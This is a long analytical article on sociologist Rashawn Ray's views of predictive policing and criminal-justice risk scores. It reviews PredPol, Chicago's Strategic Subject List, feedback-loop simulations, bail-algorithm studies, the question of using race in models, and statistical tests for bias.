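# Rashawn Ray on predictive policing, risk scores and racial bias

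## Who is Rashawn Ray, and which police tools does he discuss?

Rashawn Ray is an American sociologist who studies race, policing and social inequality. He teaches at the University of Maryland and is a senior fellow at Brookings, a policy research organisation in Washington. He has discussed predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will occur, or who will be involved in it, in order to direct police work. He worries that police records are flawed, and that software built on them can repeat racial disparities while appearing objective. He wants the public, lawmakers and independent researchers to examine these tools before police departments adopt them.

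Ray has said fairly little about predictive policing specifically. His remarks on it come from longer discussions of facial recognition, surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI) in general, nearly all from 2020 and 2021. In some of these remarks he relays other people's worries or findings, so they are weaker evidence of his own views.

### Career and current posts

Ray earned his doctorate in sociology at Indiana University in 2010, according to the University of Maryland. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists him as director of Maryland's Lab for Applied Social Science Research from 2017, a fellow at Brookings from 2019, a full professor from 2020 and a senior fellow at Brookings from 2021.

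The laboratory is his closest link to police technology. It helped develop a virtual reality training programme in which an algorithm controls how simulated people respond to an officer. Ray also led training on implicit bias, or prejudice that people don't know they hold, for thousands of police officers, soldiers and company employees. He therefore builds algorithms for police as well as criticising them. He acknowledged his own interest at a 2020 webinar, where he said that a "wild, wild West" without rules might help someone in his position, but that regulation was still needed.

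Brookings' biography, *Rashawn Ray*, now lists the laboratory among his past positions. His main executive job is at the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a social science research organisation. AIR's *Rashawn Ray, National Expert on Racial and Social Inequity* announced that he would join to lead its Equity Initiative. He is now vice president and executive director of the AIR Opportunity Fund, which AIR's *Rashawn Ray* describes as a ten-year, $225 million effort covering education, workforce development, public safety and community health.

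Ray's only federal role on police AI was a seat on the Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. The subcommittee began work in August 2023, and its remit covered bias, data security, adoption procedures and legal standards. NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024) lists ten members, including Ray, an assistant police chief from Miami, the head of AI at the data company Palantir, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Because the members were so varied, a subcommittee recommendation that Ray was willing to join may differ from what he would have written alone.

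It is unclear whether he still has the seat. NAIAC gave his term as April 2023 to March 2026, but Brookings still describes him as a current member. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which manages the committee, gives out current members' names only on request. As of July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page showed no scheduled meetings.

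### Four kinds of tool

Ray discusses several tools that people often lump together, though they forecast different things and different officials act on the results. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, treats predictions about people and predictions about places as separate approaches.

Place-based prediction forecasts where crime is most likely. The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It is based on the idea that one crime, like one earthquake, raises the chance of another nearby soon afterwards. As Law360 Canada describes the system, it appears to use the type, location and time of past crimes, and it produces a map of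 likely trouble spots for patrol officers to visit, without naming individuals. The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission found that the software analysed ten years of crime data to forecast the next twelve hours.

Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020 after about a decade, following local resistance and national criticism over racial bias. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing that June, and that Oakland followed in January 2021. Ray made his main statements during the months when some Californian cities were abandoning these systems, though he does not name PredPol or any other place-based product in his 2020 paper or webinar.

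Ray does name hot spot policing, an older practice of concentrating patrols on small areas with much recorded crime, with or without an algorithm. In New York, police used crime and arrest records to find areas where incidents clustered and sent extra officers there. According to the press report in the AI Incident Database, researchers found that crime fell and did not necessarily move elsewhere, but a federal judge criticised some of the accompanying tactics, such as stop-and-frisk, as civil rights abuses.

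Ray lists hot spot policing among police technologies that use machine learning. This grouping is too loose, because a hot spot map can be a plain count of past incidents on each block, whereas PredPol calculates a new forecast for the hours ahead. Evidence that extra patrols in high-crime areas reduce crime therefore does not show that forecasting software works better than a simple count, and flaws in one company's software do not discredit hot spot patrols.

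A person-based risk score is a number estimating how likely a named person is to commit a crime or be a victim of one. Ray's example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people using police records, including their arrests and the times they had been shot or assaulted. Police officers used the scores to decide whom to watch or visit. Ray describes the list, together with Chicago's later Crime and Victimization Risk Model, as predicting who might commit more crime after an arrest. This description is incomplete because the scores also estimated people's risk of becoming victims. Ray also reports that Chicago's inspector general found the software unreliable and the data poor.

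A personal score can have consequences for someone who has done nothing wrong. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes how Florida police hounded a minor because an algorithm had rated the child likely to break the law. A place forecast can also bring unwelcome police attention, but to whoever is in the area.

Courts and prisons use a different product, the risk assessment instrument, to inform decisions on bail, sentence or release. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, which is not by Ray, explains one called the Public Safety Assessment. It takes in a defendant's age, history of misconduct and some other factors. Out come three scores:

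- the risk of a conviction for any new crime,
- the risk of a conviction for a new violent crime,
- the risk of failing to appear in court.

A set of rules then turns the scores into recommended release conditions, with stricter conditions for higher scores, and a judge can overrule the recommendation. The judge usually acts on the score when the defendant's case is already open, whereas a police score may prompt officers' first contact with a person.

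Ray's 2020 paper moves directly from a sentence on courts that score prisoners before release to the Chicago list, which was a police tool. There is a case for considering them together, because both use criminal justice records and give each person a number. But evidence that a bail algorithm works well does little to show whether a police list of future suspects does.

The subcommittee on which Ray sat classified the tools differently, by what police do with the output. NAIAC put forecasts of crime locations under resource allocation, along with predictions of a person's risk of victimisation or gang involvement, reasoning that officers still have to use their own judgement. It put scores used as a basis for a prolonged stop, a search or an arrest under a separate heading, along with bail algorithms. A list like Chicago's could fall under either heading, depending on whether an officer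 uses it to offer help or make an arrest. Oddly, the working group with "Predictive Policing" in its name took on risk scoring in the first year, while no group listed location forecasts as a priority.

### What Ray has said, and when

Ray's fullest statement is *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition, law enforcement, and algorithmic bias*, which Brookings published in 2020. It is mostly about facial recognition and surveillance. Ray writes that face-matching software is less accurate for women and for Black people, and that about 60% of white Americans trust police to use it, compared with a little over 40% of Black Americans. He also discusses San Diego's sensor-equipped street lights, police drones, access to private doorbell cameras, and the monitoring of phone and social media data around a protest at the University of North Carolina.

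Ray discusses predictive tools in only a few paragraphs. His introduction opens with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have yet to commit, and he writes that AI can now "supposedly" determine who will commit crime and where. He later reports, in a single sentence on hot spot policing, that people "wonder whether it is simply racial profiling under a predictive policing name", but he neither endorses nor rejects that view. His discussion of predictive tools ends with two short paragraphs on Chicago and on court algorithms. The five questions that follow apply to police technology broadly, though several of his examples concern facial recognition and cameras.

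According to the disclosure at the end of the paper, Microsoft supported the Brookings AI initiative that produced it, and Amazon gave Brookings general, unrestricted support. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. Ray does not appear to have softened his criticism of Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition. He recounts how it mislabelled professional athletes in Boston as criminals and did the same to one in five California lawmakers. He also discusses the doorbell-camera company Ring and its partnerships with 400 police departments, but does not mention that Amazon owns it. The funders' interests are more relevant to what he wrote about cameras and facial recognition than to his short passages about crime forecasts.

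On 19 June 2020, less than a month after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Ray joined a webinar on policing, health care and hiring. Brookings published the transcript as *Race, Artificial Intelligence, and Systemic Inequalities* (2020), and it is the best source for his spoken views. The moderator, the Brookings scholar Nicol Turner Lee, asked whether developers working on criminal justice would always start from flawed data. Ray said they would if they used existing crime data, which he said was often inaccurate and incomplete. He also criticised police departments for adopting free products that nobody had tested or certified.

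Ray made his most hopeful remark about prediction in the same webinar. An audience member asked whether any research showed that AI could reduce inequity, and the panel was silent for long enough that Turner Lee remarked on it. Ray then cited the algorithms used for bail hearings and parole. He said some showed "a lot of promise" and some had predicted outcomes a little better than judges did.

His other appearances from this period add less. In August 2020 he and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, were guests on the first episode of TechTank, a Brookings podcast. The episode was about racial bias in technology, and Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation partners with Lawfare to launch new TechTank podcast* mentions criminal justice algorithms as one of several topics. He returned on 31 May 2021 for Brookings' *Did citizens' use of technology deliver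 justice for George Floyd?* (2021), which was about technology in the criminal justice process, including bystanders' phone recordings and police body cameras. Around the same month, he and Turner Lee discussed the dangers of surveillance technology in policing on another podcast, Technically Human.

Ray testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 24 February 2021. The hearing was about bias in traffic stops rather than predictive policing (Brookings, *Examining equity in transportation safety enforcement*, 2021), and Ray used it to present his virtual reality training.

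Ray appears to have published nothing about predictive tools in 2025 or 2026. His recent work for Brookings covers other subjects, such as how sustained protest changes policy (*Protest changes policy when communities stay organized*, about June 2026). The views below therefore date from 2020, and he may have revised them since.

Ray expects AI to benefit policing. It could help officers deter and solve crime, make departments more efficient, save money and staff time, and even reduce racial disparities. But he also thinks algorithms can reproduce people's prejudiced decisions, and that existing crime data are a poor foundation. He therefore thinks companies should have to show that their products predict similarly for people of different races and genders, and that the public should hear about a tool before police start using it. He wants a moratorium on full-scale use until researchers,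 preferably from outside the police, have compared the results of pilot studies with those of existing methods.

Ray proposes the moratorium in the part of the paper on facial recognition, although he words it as a rule about "AI" in criminal cases. At the webinar, he raised the idea again for police technology in general. Together, the two passages can fairly be read as covering crime forecasts and personal risk scores, but he has not explicitly applied the moratorium to either.

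## How can police data lead an algorithm to repeat racial disparities?

Ray criticised existing crime data at the June 2020 Brookings webinar but did not explain how bad records lead to unequal policing. Other researchers have explained this in some detail. Police records are a skewed sample of crime, and sending officers to places with more recorded crime can skew the sample further.

### What police records measure

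An arrest requires an offence and an officer who sees it or answers a call about it and then decides to arrest someone. If two streets have the same amount of drug use and police patrol only one of them, that street will have more drug arrests. An arrest record therefore measures police activity as well as crime. The problem is worst for offences such as drug possession, where there is usually no victim to call the police.

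Arrests can also understate crime in poor areas. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes an experimental forecasting model whose developers compared crime with arrests across Chicago. When crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poor areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers attributed the drop to stretched police forces putting wealthy neighbourhoods first.

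Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But willingness to call the police varies. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. Some research also finds less willingness to report in poorer neighbourhoods, although a later analysis found this only among men.

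Heavy patrolling inflates a neighbourhood's crime record, while distrust of the police lowers it. Lum and Isaac (2016) wrote in *To predict and serve?* that nobody knows the net effect and that it probably depends on the type of crime. The same neighbourhood could have too many patrols looking for drugs and too few responding to burglaries.

### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime. Past patrols concentrated on A, so A has 600 of the 1,000 crimes on record. The city has ten patrols, and each finds five crimes a month wherever it goes. If the city assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, six go to A and find 30 crimes a month, while four go to B and find 20. The new records also split 60/40. After a year the totals are 960 and 640, and the police could easily take the unchanged split as confirmation that A has more crime.

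Now suppose the police send all ten patrols to whichever district ranks first. A gains 50 records a month and B gains none. A's share of the records reaches 75% after a year and keeps climbing, even though both districts still have the same amount of actual crime.

Crimes reported by victims weaken this feedback loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents of each district report 25 crimes a month, on top of those that patrols find. If patrols are divided in proportion to recorded crime, they slowly drift back towards an even split. Sending every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime still distorts the records, but District A's share of recorded crime levels off at 75%.

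| Where patrols go | Who supplies new records | A's share after a year | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | Patrols only | 60% | 60% |
| All to the top district | Patrols only | 75% | Close to 100% |
| In proportion to past records | Patrols and victims | 57% | 50% |
| All to the top district | Patrols and victims | 68% | 75% |

PredPol, which forecast crime by location, was closer to the rule that favours the top district, because it flagged only the places with the highest predicted crime.

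In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled an officer who visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random, with each area's chance of a visit proportional to its past recorded crime. If the areas have equal crime, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and on which area the officer happens to visit early on, and police can't learn from the records that the areas are alike.

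Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime also eventually concentrates them in one area if crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another. If the officer splits visits evenly, about 52% of new records come from the second area. If the officer then divides visits in that proportion, the second area's share of new records rises to about 55%, and eventually the officer visits only that area.

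Ensign and colleagues also tried the model on estimated drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California. Matching patrols to crime would have sent 61% of them to the area with more crime. When the model counted only crimes that police discovered, it ended up sending 100% there. Their formula gives about 66% when victims' reports and police discoveries count equally, so including reports removes most of the error in this case. However, the formula assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

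Victims' reports can also introduce bias. *Predictive Policing*, a 2024 survey of the mathematics by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, describes other researchers' simulation of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, which used the city's actual reporting rates. Districts with lower reporting rates received too few predicted hot spots for the amount of crime they had. Switching from arrest data to victims' reports can therefore reduce excessive policing in some places but leave others with too little protection.

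### The Oakland simulation

Bias in police records is hard to measure because no city has a complete list of its crimes to compare them with. Lum and Isaac got around this by studying drug crime. They built a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside the clusters.

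They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The rate for people of other races was 1.5 times the white rate. The forecasts did not affect later records in this run, so the disparity came from the existing data, not a feedback loop.

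To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts then focused more and more on the places the algorithm was already targeting. This shows that a loop is possible, but the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation can't measure how strong a loop would be in practice.

Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One was that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. She replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included incidents without an arrest. Another was that people may use drugs away from home, which would make a map of where users live misleading. Lum cited research suggesting that most drug use happens in homes or at social gatherings, and noted that about 65% of the recorded incidents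 involved possession.

The most serious objection was that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum said she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of drug use. That is a good reason, but police have unusual discretion over drug offences, so the twofold disparity in Oakland is a poor guide to what would happen with burglary.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions

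In 2021 the news outlet The Markup published an analysis of forecasts that PredPol had sent to police. Millions of them had been stored on an unsecured server. After exclusions, the analysis covered more than 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US cities and counties, dated between February 2018 and January 2021. Each forecast marked a 500-by-500-foot box for officers to patrol. The journalists compared the boxes with census data on the surrounding neighbourhoods, which typically had 600 to 3,000 residents.

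In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. They had a higher proportion of low-income households in 27 jurisdictions and of white residents in only eight. But the correlation between the number of forecasts and a group's share of residents was fairly weak overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

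PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no information about residents' race. He said areas received more boxes because people there reported more crime. He also called the data "erroneous", partly because they included test forecasts made after some departments had stopped using the software. The Markup said it had removed forecasts outside the dates when each department used the product.

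MacDonald could be right about reported crime, because The Markup could not check whether the predicted crimes happened. Ray has allowed for both explanations, saying at the webinar, in a discussion of bail and parole algorithms, that Black people might live in neighbourhoods that are "overpoliced and have higher levels of crime". But MacDonald's explanation does not work well for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. PredPol said it advised departments not to forecast them, yet The Markup found nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts in Piscataway, New Jersey. Some police were therefore using the software the way Lum and Isaac had simulated.

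It is much less clear that the forecasts changed what police did. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers responded to fewer than 2% of them, although the records may be incomplete. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. If officers ignore the forecasts, the software can't start a feedback loop. The Markup's analysis is good evidence that the forecasts were unequally distributed, but it does not show that they made policing more unequal.

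### The Los Angeles field trial

PredPol's developers had already tested for racial bias using data from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from an experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a crime analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims.

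The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

The random assignment makes this stronger evidence about actual arrests than a simulation, but Johnson and colleagues point out that some of the groups were small. In the Foothill division, arrests of Black people were 4.5 times as high with the algorithm as without it, compared with 1.6 times for Latinos and 1.9 times for white people. Police arrested so few Black people there that the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference.

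The trial also used human analysts as its standard, so if they were already sending officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would have passed. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with, or whether the software affected stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Because the two methods alternated from day to day in the same divisions, the trial could not show how either would change police records over several years.

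According to The Markup, one of PredPol's founders also led a 2018 study of the software. It estimated that if Indianapolis had used PredPol, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. PredPol told The Markup that it had not given the study to its police customers because the research was independent academic work.

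### What newer studies add

These studies are now mostly of historical interest. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, effectively bought it in 2023. In newer studies, researchers have looked more closely at whether the software is any worse than the methods it replaced.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spot maps in Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records, under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. The crimes that simulated officers detected each day shaped the next day's patrols.

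PredPol and hot spot maps both produced feedback loops. On average, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, but by the last day, a hot spot map based on a year of data was the most accurate in six. PredPol also had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five settings, but Semsar and colleagues warn that its bias grew quickly and might become worse than that of hot spot maps over a longer period.

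In some settings, the bias ran towards heavier policing of white neighbourhoods, so the Oakland pattern may not hold everywhere. However, the simulation treated Baltimore's police records as the full set of crimes, so it could not correct for offences that police never recorded.

Ray reported the worry that hot spot policing is racial profiling under another name. The Baltimore simulation can't show whether that is true, but it suggests that returning to simpler maps would not remove the feedback loop.

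Other recent work looks for problems in the records before anyone uses them for forecasting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags outliers. This could help an auditor decide where to look, but it can't estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

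Ray's main example of a flawed predictive tool is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people rather than places. Chicago police began using it in 2012, and Ziosi and Pruss say the Illinois Institute of Technology made it. According to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment*, police started with data on everyone they had arrested in the previous four years. The score estimated a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting.

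Using arrests in the score can introduce bias, as it can in place-based forecasts. People in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods are more likely to have arrest records, even if they behave no differently from people elsewhere. A critique by redshiftzero, in *predictive policing*, adds that the later Crime and Victimization Risk Model gave weight to a person's links with people arrested alongside them. A minor arrest could therefore raise someone's score because of who else was arrested.

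Lum and Isaac recount that in late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record, but he was one of about 400 people then on the list. The Daily Herald reports that the list was officially meant for such visits, which could include outreach workers, but that police also used the scores to pick people for targeted arrests.

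The Chicago Sun-Times obtained a version of the list in 2017 after a long legal fight. It reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, according to The Markup, and that some had no violent record. The 85% figure does not prove the scores were wrong, because shootings do not affect all groups equally. To test the scores for bias, researchers would need to compare them with who was later involved in shootings.

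In *Predictions put into practice*, the RAND researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list did not appear to protect people, and police may have used it mainly to find suspects.

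The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, published in January 2020, says that police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and its successor. The office's announcement, *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*, names unreliable scores, improperly trained officers and a lack of controls among its concerns. By then the system held data on more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of colour, according to the ACLU of Illinois.

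The Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) reports that police had already shut the system down in November 2019. Ziosi and Pruss write that the closure followed investigations that found the list inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. But the Daily Herald reports that police had told the inspector general in August that they would stop using it when their federal grant ran out the next month, so the loss of funding may have mattered as much as the criticism.

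In his 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Ray wrote that replicated prejudice "seemed to be the case with Chicago". The inspector general's findings clearly support his complaint that the software was unreliable. His argument about race is plausible given the use of arrest data, but it rests more on the Sun-Times' reporting and on how the scores worked.

### When police use a tool unequally

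Ray is also concerned that police can use an accurate tool on one group and leave another alone, which better data would not fix. In his example, police used geofencing in a 2017 dispute over "Silent Sam", a Confederate statue at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Geofencing draws a virtual boundary around a place and collects phone and social media data from people inside it.

At the Brookings webinar, Ray said that police used geofencing on the group calling for the statue's removal but not on the group defending it. His paper is more cautious, saying that "many wondered" why police monitored the anti-racism protesters but not white supremacists, and that others questioned whether the monitoring was legal.

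Geofencing does not forecast crime, so the case doesn't show how accurate predictive policing is. But police make similar choices when they act on predictive scores like Chicago's. To detect this kind of discrimination, an audit would need records of what officers did with the results, as well as the data and the algorithm.

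## Can these tools be made fair, and should they take race into account?

Ray thinks designers cannot make an algorithm fair just by leaving race out of it. At the 2020 Brookings webinar, he criticised computer scientists and statisticians who assume that race plays no part in a model if nobody mentions it. "We have to center race in the models that we create," he said. Chicago's software did not use race, and in his paper from the same year Ray made the narrower claim that leaving it out "may lead to more bias than including it".

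Ray does not explain how a model should use race. A designer could give the model each person's race, or use race only to check the results. His example at the webinar involved neither. When his lab helped build a training simulator for police, it recruited officers who varied in race, gender, age, region and experience. Some replies from the simulated characters annoyed officers from the Deep South but did not bother officers from Philadelphia or New York, so a simulator based on one department would have been flawed.

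### How race gets into a model that omits it

COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending, does not take race as an input. Journalists at ProPublica nevertheless found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk and then not reoffend, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts. White defendants were more likely to be labeled low risk and then commit another crime. The overall error rate was similar for both groups, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019).

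A model can pick up race indirectly from a person's neighbourhood and arrest history. Fay Cobb Payton, a professor of information technology on Ray's panel, said her ZIP code would have predicted that she would never earn a doctorate.

The same arrest record can also mean different things in different places. Suppose two men each have two drug arrests, but police catch one drug offence in five on the first man's street and one in twenty on the second man's. The first man has probably committed about ten offences and the second about forty, but a model based only on arrests will treat them alike. If the first street is mostly Black and the second mostly white, a model that included race could learn to give the first man's arrests less weight.

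Whether the model would learn this depends on what it predicts. If it predicts the next arrest, there is nothing to correct, because both men are about equally likely to be arrested again. If neither man had a record, the model might even give the Black man a higher score, because heavier patrols make his first arrest more likely. Knowing race reduces bias only if the model predicts an outcome that patrols do not distort much, such as being shot. Chicago's list forecast involvement in shootings, so Ray's claim is plausible there, but he does not describe any test of it.

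The outcome a tool is trained to predict may matter more than its inputs. Turner Lee, the webinar's moderator, gave the example of a healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs to select them for a chronic disease programme. It passed over Black patients, who had higher rates of chronic illness but lower costs. Arrest data can distort a crime model's predictions in the same way. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions instead, so that a wrongful arrest would not count as reoffending. This removes only part of the bias, because courts can convict only the people police and prosecutors bring before them.

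### Objections to using race as an input

The US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to treat people differently by race. The government must have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. A staff memo for the 2021 House hearing at which Ray testified describes a case from Maricopa County, Arizona, where sheriff's officers used race as a factor in deciding which drivers to stop. A federal court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A police department that raised or lowered people's risk scores by race would invite a similar challenge, even if it was trying to correct for bias.

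Taking race into account also raises an ethical objection. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of two defendants with the same age, sex and criminal history, one Black and rated high risk, the other white and rated low risk. Most people would call that unfair, even if race helped to predict violence on average, because the correlation may result from past discrimination. The paper concludes that tests of whether a tool treats similar people alike should consider age and sex but ignore race.

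*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reports that among defendants a tool had rated low risk, a racial gap in reoffending became detectable after about nine months. The paper suggests that housing, employment and social support may explain some of the gap. Adding race to the tool might improve its forecasts, but it would make people's scores depend on disadvantages they did not choose.

Using race only to test a tool raises fewer problems because it changes nobody's score. Dariely Rodriguez, a civil rights lawyer on Ray's panel, noted that most employers covered by civil rights law already collect data on race and can use it to audit their hiring software. Researchers can also check how much race matters to a model. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* estimated the chance that someone police had stopped was carrying a weapon, then repeated the analysis without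 race.

Another option is to include race while building the model, then score everyone as if they were the same race. This stops neighbourhood from standing in for race and gives otherwise identical people identical scores. But it would not help the first man in the example above, because the model would have to use his race to discount his arrests.

*Racializing Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, rejects this whole debate. It argues that both adjusting these tools and abolishing them can legitimise the role that race plays in structuring society, even when reformers focus on racial disparities. That is a reason to ask whether a score is needed at all, but an auditor still needs data on race to find out whether an existing tool is harming people. Ray's argument for using race data in audits is much easier to defend than scoring people by race.

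### The New York bail study

Ray told the webinar that some bail and parole algorithms showed promise "particularly because they take into account race". But in the best-known bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built an algorithm that used a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

Researchers used more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict missed court dates. They then simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates.

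The unadjusted algorithm would have jailed a slightly higher proportion of Black and Hispanic defendants than judges did. When the researchers required equal release rates for each racial group, missed court dates still fell by about 23%, so making the algorithm fairer reduced its accuracy only slightly. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that fairness tools could even make predictions of violent crime more accurate. But an algorithm that guarantees equal release rates has to consider race when it decides whom to release, so it could face the same constitutional objection as a model that uses race as an input.

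The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may have noticed something in court that was not in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. The algorithm still did better than those judges. But the main figures also rely on estimates for people who stayed in jail, and on the assumption that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations exactly.

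The study is also weak evidence about predictive policing. Courts know when a defendant misses a hearing, whether or not police patrol that person's street, but crime forecasts are rarely based on such a reliable outcome.

### What happens when judges use the scores

Later evidence supports Ray's remark that algorithms can predict some outcomes a little better than judges, though better predictions help only if judges use them well. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

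Albright (2024) studied a real bail system in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%, though some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Albright attributes the increase to judges' fear of being blamed if someone they release commits a violent crime, because a lenient recommendation helps shield them from that blame. An algorithm can therefore change decisions without giving judges new information about a defendant, an effect the simulation in New York could not capture.

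Judges may also respond differently to risk estimates depending on who the defendant is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about defendants, with or without a risk estimate. Adding the estimate reduced the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The cases were hypothetical, and the difference was in wealth, not race. Still, an audit of the algorithm's predictions alone would miss this kind of effect.

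### Ray's test for similar predictions

In his Brookings paper, Ray proposes that companies produce statistically significant results showing that their algorithms "predict similarly" across races, genders, and combinations of the two. At the webinar he suggested the .05 level, the usual academic standard, and said others preferred .01 or .001. He said a result at that level meant there was no bias.

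This gets the test backwards. A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two groups were the same. A p-value below .05 is evidence that they differ, but a higher one may only mean that the company tested too few people.

Suppose a company compares false positive rates, meaning the share of people who do not go on to offend whom the tool labels high risk. Among 100 such people in each of two racial groups, it finds rates of 30% and 40%. The gap is about 1.5 times its standard error (z ≈ 1.5), short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the .05 level. A second company tests 10,000 such people per group and finds rates of 30% and 32%. Its gap is much smaller but significant (z ≈ 3.1). If regulators treated "no significant difference" as a pass, the first company would pass and the second would fail. The stricter .001 level would make passing easier, because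 a gap would need a z of about 3.3 to count as significant, and both companies would pass.

An equivalence test would suit Ray's purpose better. Regulators would first decide how large a gap they could tolerate, say five percentage points. The company would then have to show that the true gap was probably smaller than that in either direction, which means the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap would have to lie between −5 and +5 points. The first company would fail because its interval runs from about −1 to 21 points, while the second would pass because its interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1.

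A company can't pass this test by collecting less data. If both groups had a true false positive rate of 30%, it would need about 1,400 people who did not reoffend in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. Ray also wants results for combinations of race and gender, so each of those groups would need about that many. A small police department could not supply that much data alone.

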